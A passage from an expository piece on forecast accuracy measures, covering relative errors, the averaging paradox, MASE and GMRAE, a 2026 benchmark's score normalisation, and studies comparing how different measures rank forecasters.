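Adding up the errors over several days before dividing makes extreme ratios much rarer. With n independent days, the chance that the benchmark's total error is below a small value x shrinks like xⁿ, so the ratio has a finite mean if n is at least 2 and a finite variance if n is at least 3. In Armstrong and Collopy's data, 2.1% of the annual one-step RAEs and 4.1% of the quarterly ones were below 0.01 or above 10. When they summed the errors over the whole forecast horizon first, these shares fell to 0.3%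 and 0.7%.

However, summing errors over horizons made rankings of one-step forecasts less consistent. Rankings based on a subsample's summed errors had an average correlation of 0.51 with the full-sample ranking, compared with 0.77 for rankings based on the subsample's one-step errors. Summing the errors of many one-day forecasts avoids mixing horizons.

### The averaging paradox

If a forecaster's error is twice the last-value forecast's on one asset and half of it on another, the arithmetic mean of the relative errors, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, so the forecaster seems 25% worse. If the forecaster is the benchmark instead, the last-value forecast's relative errors are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each method seems 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 whichever method is the benchmark.

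Davydenko and Fildes describe this as a bias towards overrating the benchmark. If a forecast's error is 5 and the benchmark's is 10, the ratio is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the value for equal errors. If the two errors are swapped, the ratio is 2, which is 1 above that value, so doubling the benchmark's error counts against a forecast more than halving it counts in its favour.

The paradox applies to MASE too, because MASE over several series is an arithmetic mean of ratios. Write dᵢ for the denominator of series i. Then

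MASE = (1/Σnᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ |eᵢₜ| / dᵢ = Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ, where rᵢ = MAEᵢ / dᵢ

The equality holds because dᵢ is the same for every forecast of a series, so the sum over t is nᵢ times the MAE divided by dᵢ.

The arithmetic mean is still the right summary for an investor who holds less of the volatile assets and more of the calm ones, so that the last value's typical error costs the same amount of money on each. If a forecaster halves the error on one asset and doubles it on another, the investor saves half of that amount on the first but loses the full amount on the second, so the forecaster's errors cost 25% more than the last value's. The geometric mean is the better choice for somebody who only wants to know which method forecasts better in general, with no positions in mind, because nothing then justifies giving a doubling more weight than a halving. Its ranking of forecasters also doesn't depend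 on the benchmark, since the denominators cancel.

GMRAE favours methods with many tiny errors and a few huge ones because it takes the geometric mean over individual forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes illustrate this with two methods whose errors have the same variance. One method's errors are normal, and the other's are fat-tailed, following Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The GMRAE of the fat-tailed method relative to the normal one is 0.69, although their RMSEs are equal. The ratio of their expected absolute errors is 0.80, so part of the apparent advantage comes from taking the geometric mean.

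AvgRelMAE computes each series' MAE before taking the geometric mean, so with enough forecasts per series it would settle at 0.80. With one forecast per series, it equals GMRAE. In Davydenko and Fildes's experiments, the difference became negligible once each series had more than four forecasts.

### How a 2026 benchmark normalises its scores

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce MUSE-Bench in *Beyond Numerical Time Series*. The benchmark has 14 datasets, ranging from electricity and traffic to sales and share prices. For each dataset and horizon, they divide a forecast's MASE by the MASE of a seasonal naive forecast on the same target points. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios, weighting every combination of dataset and horizon equally.

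The second step repairs most of what is wrong with MASE. If a dataset has only one series, the training-period denominator cancels completely, and a score of 1 means a tie with the naive forecast at that horizon. With several series, the denominators remain as weights:

score = (Σ |eᵢₜ| / dᵢ) / (Σ |bᵢₜ| / dᵢ)

A series with low volatility in the training period still gets more weight than the others, but that low volatility no longer inflates the overall score.

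All 23 models in the detailed results scored above 1 on 88 US shares and on a second set of nine financial series. The best on the shares, TimesFM-2.5, scored 1.01, although its MAPE of 1.8% would have looked excellent by itself. If the seasonal naive forecast had repeated week-old share prices, repeating the latest price would have scored well below 1 (about 0.75 over a week on a random walk). Scores this close to 1 therefore suggest that the benchmark for shares was in effect the latest price.

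On a third financial dataset, by contrast, Chronos-2 had a MAPE of 131%, probably because many of the values are close to zero, but its relative score of 0.71 means it beat the naive forecast. Ranking by MAPE would put these forecasts far behind its share forecasts, which did not beat the naive forecast.

Chen and colleagues also let a language model, Qwen3.6, revise Chronos-2's share forecasts using news and other context. This lowered the score from 1.19 to 1.11. Readers of a report that compared only the two versions would see a 6% improvement, but not that the revised forecasts were still worse than the naive forecast.

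The choice of average matters in these results too. An older model, Moirai 1.0, beat the seasonal naive forecast on 11 of the 14 datasets but scored 6.9 on the US shares and 5.9 on the second financial set. The arithmetic mean of its 14 scores is 1.60, the geometric mean is 1.06 and the median is 0.78. All three are correct, but the two financial scores raise both means above 1, which is the seasonal naive forecast's own score.

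### Do the measures rank forecasters alike?

If all reasonable measures ranked forecasters the same way, much of this would affect only how we read the scores. The classic test, Armstrong and Collopy's 1992 experiment, covered six measures, including relative errors, on subsamples of 90 annual and 101 quarterly series. The table uses average rank correlations to show how closely the rankings from different subsamples agreed under four of the measures.

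| Forecast horizon | RMSE | MAPE | GMRAE | MdRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 8 quarters | −0.13 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 6 years | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Armstrong and Collopy conclude that relative errors are the most reliable. The averages support this only weakly, and the quarterly results don't support it at all. GMRAE was much steadier than MAPE on annual series but much less steady on quarterly ones. Extreme RAEs were about twice as common in the quarterly data, which may partly explain the difference.

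The estimate that GMRAE needs only 18 series to match MAPE with 49 comes from the one-year forecasts alone. The same formula applied to the one-quarter forecasts gives about 48 series for GMRAE and 21 for MAPE.

They also compared the measures' rankings with one another. On one subsample of 18 annual series, the average correlation between two measures' rankings was 0.34, and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE was −0.31. On all 90 annual series, the average was 0.68, and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE was 0.79. They take the increase as a sign that the measures capture the same thing and that noise causes much of the disagreement in small samples.

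This is plausible, but some of the disagreement remained. On the full set, the count of how often a method beats the random walk had a correlation of only 0.29 with RMSE and 0.35 with MAPE. The count doesn't reflect the size of the errors, however large the sample is.

Armstrong and Collopy say they don't know whether these results hold beyond economic and demographic data, and there is some reason to doubt that they hold for asset prices. Good and bad methods can differ by a lot on series with strong trends, but competent forecasts of prices are usually within a few percent of the last value. Separating the methods should therefore take many more series, and different measures can easily give conflicting results when the gaps are so small.

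Later studies of large samples, including Koutsandreas and others (2021), support the same conclusion. The simulation in *Foundation or Formula?*, which compares Google's TimesFM-3 with five classical methods, appears to be a counterexample. On one seasonal process, the seasonal naive forecast has the lowest MAPE, but automatic ARIMA has the lowest MASE on all but the shortest series.

Most of that disagreement comes from how the paper presents the results. Its MAPE figures pool all four series lengths, including the shortest, on which ARIMA did very badly, with a MASE of 2.28 against 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast. Averaging MASE over the same four lengths gives the same order as MAPE, with 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast, 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.27 for ARIMA.

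With this averaging, MAPE and MASE have the same winner on seven of the eight processes for which MAPE exists. The exception is a drifting process, the one most like a share price. There TimesFM-3 beats a combination of three classical methods by 2% on MAPE, and the combination wins by 1% on MASE, but both gaps are too small to mean much.

The same simulation showed a more serious conflict between absolute and squared errors. On a process where about 70% of the values are zero, TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE of the six main methods but was beaten on the squared version of the measure at every series length. Forecasting zero at every step gave an even lower MASE. MASE favors forecasts of the median, which is zero or close to it on such data, while the squared version favors forecasts of the mean. Daily price changes of a token that rarely trades would behave similarly.

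Davydenko and Fildes split the manufacturer's 4,779 expert-adjusted sales forecasts into upward and downward adjustments and found disagreement between error measures that more data would not remove. The table shows how much the adjustments changed each error measure, so negative numbers are improvements.

| | Upward (3,394) | Downward (1,385) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | +58% | −36% | +19% |
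| Median percentage error | −19% | −28% | −20% |
| Average norm ratio | +14% | −27% | +3% |
| MASE | 0% | −26% | −6% |
| GMRAE | −7% | −30% | −14% |
| AvgRelMAE | −4% | −29% | −10% |

Every measure shows that the downward adjustments helped, but results for the upward ones range from a large loss in accuracy to a clear gain. Upward adjustments tended to do the most harm when sales turned out low and the most good when sales turned out high, so dividing by sales magnifies the harm and shrinks the benefit. MAPE has the same problem with optimistic forecasts of a token's price, because their errors are largest when the price has crashed and the denominator is small.

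In MUSE-Bench, too, the measures disagree despite thousands of evaluation windows. Fifteen models have a lower overall MASE than the seasonal naive forecast, but ten of them have a higher MAPE than that forecast. Values near zero are probably the cause, since MAPEs on the benchmark's German energy data range from 369% to 6,804%. Predicting zero for everything ranks ahead of five of the other 30 entries by MAPE, including a forecast of the historical mean, but ahead of only two by MASE, both general-purpose language models.
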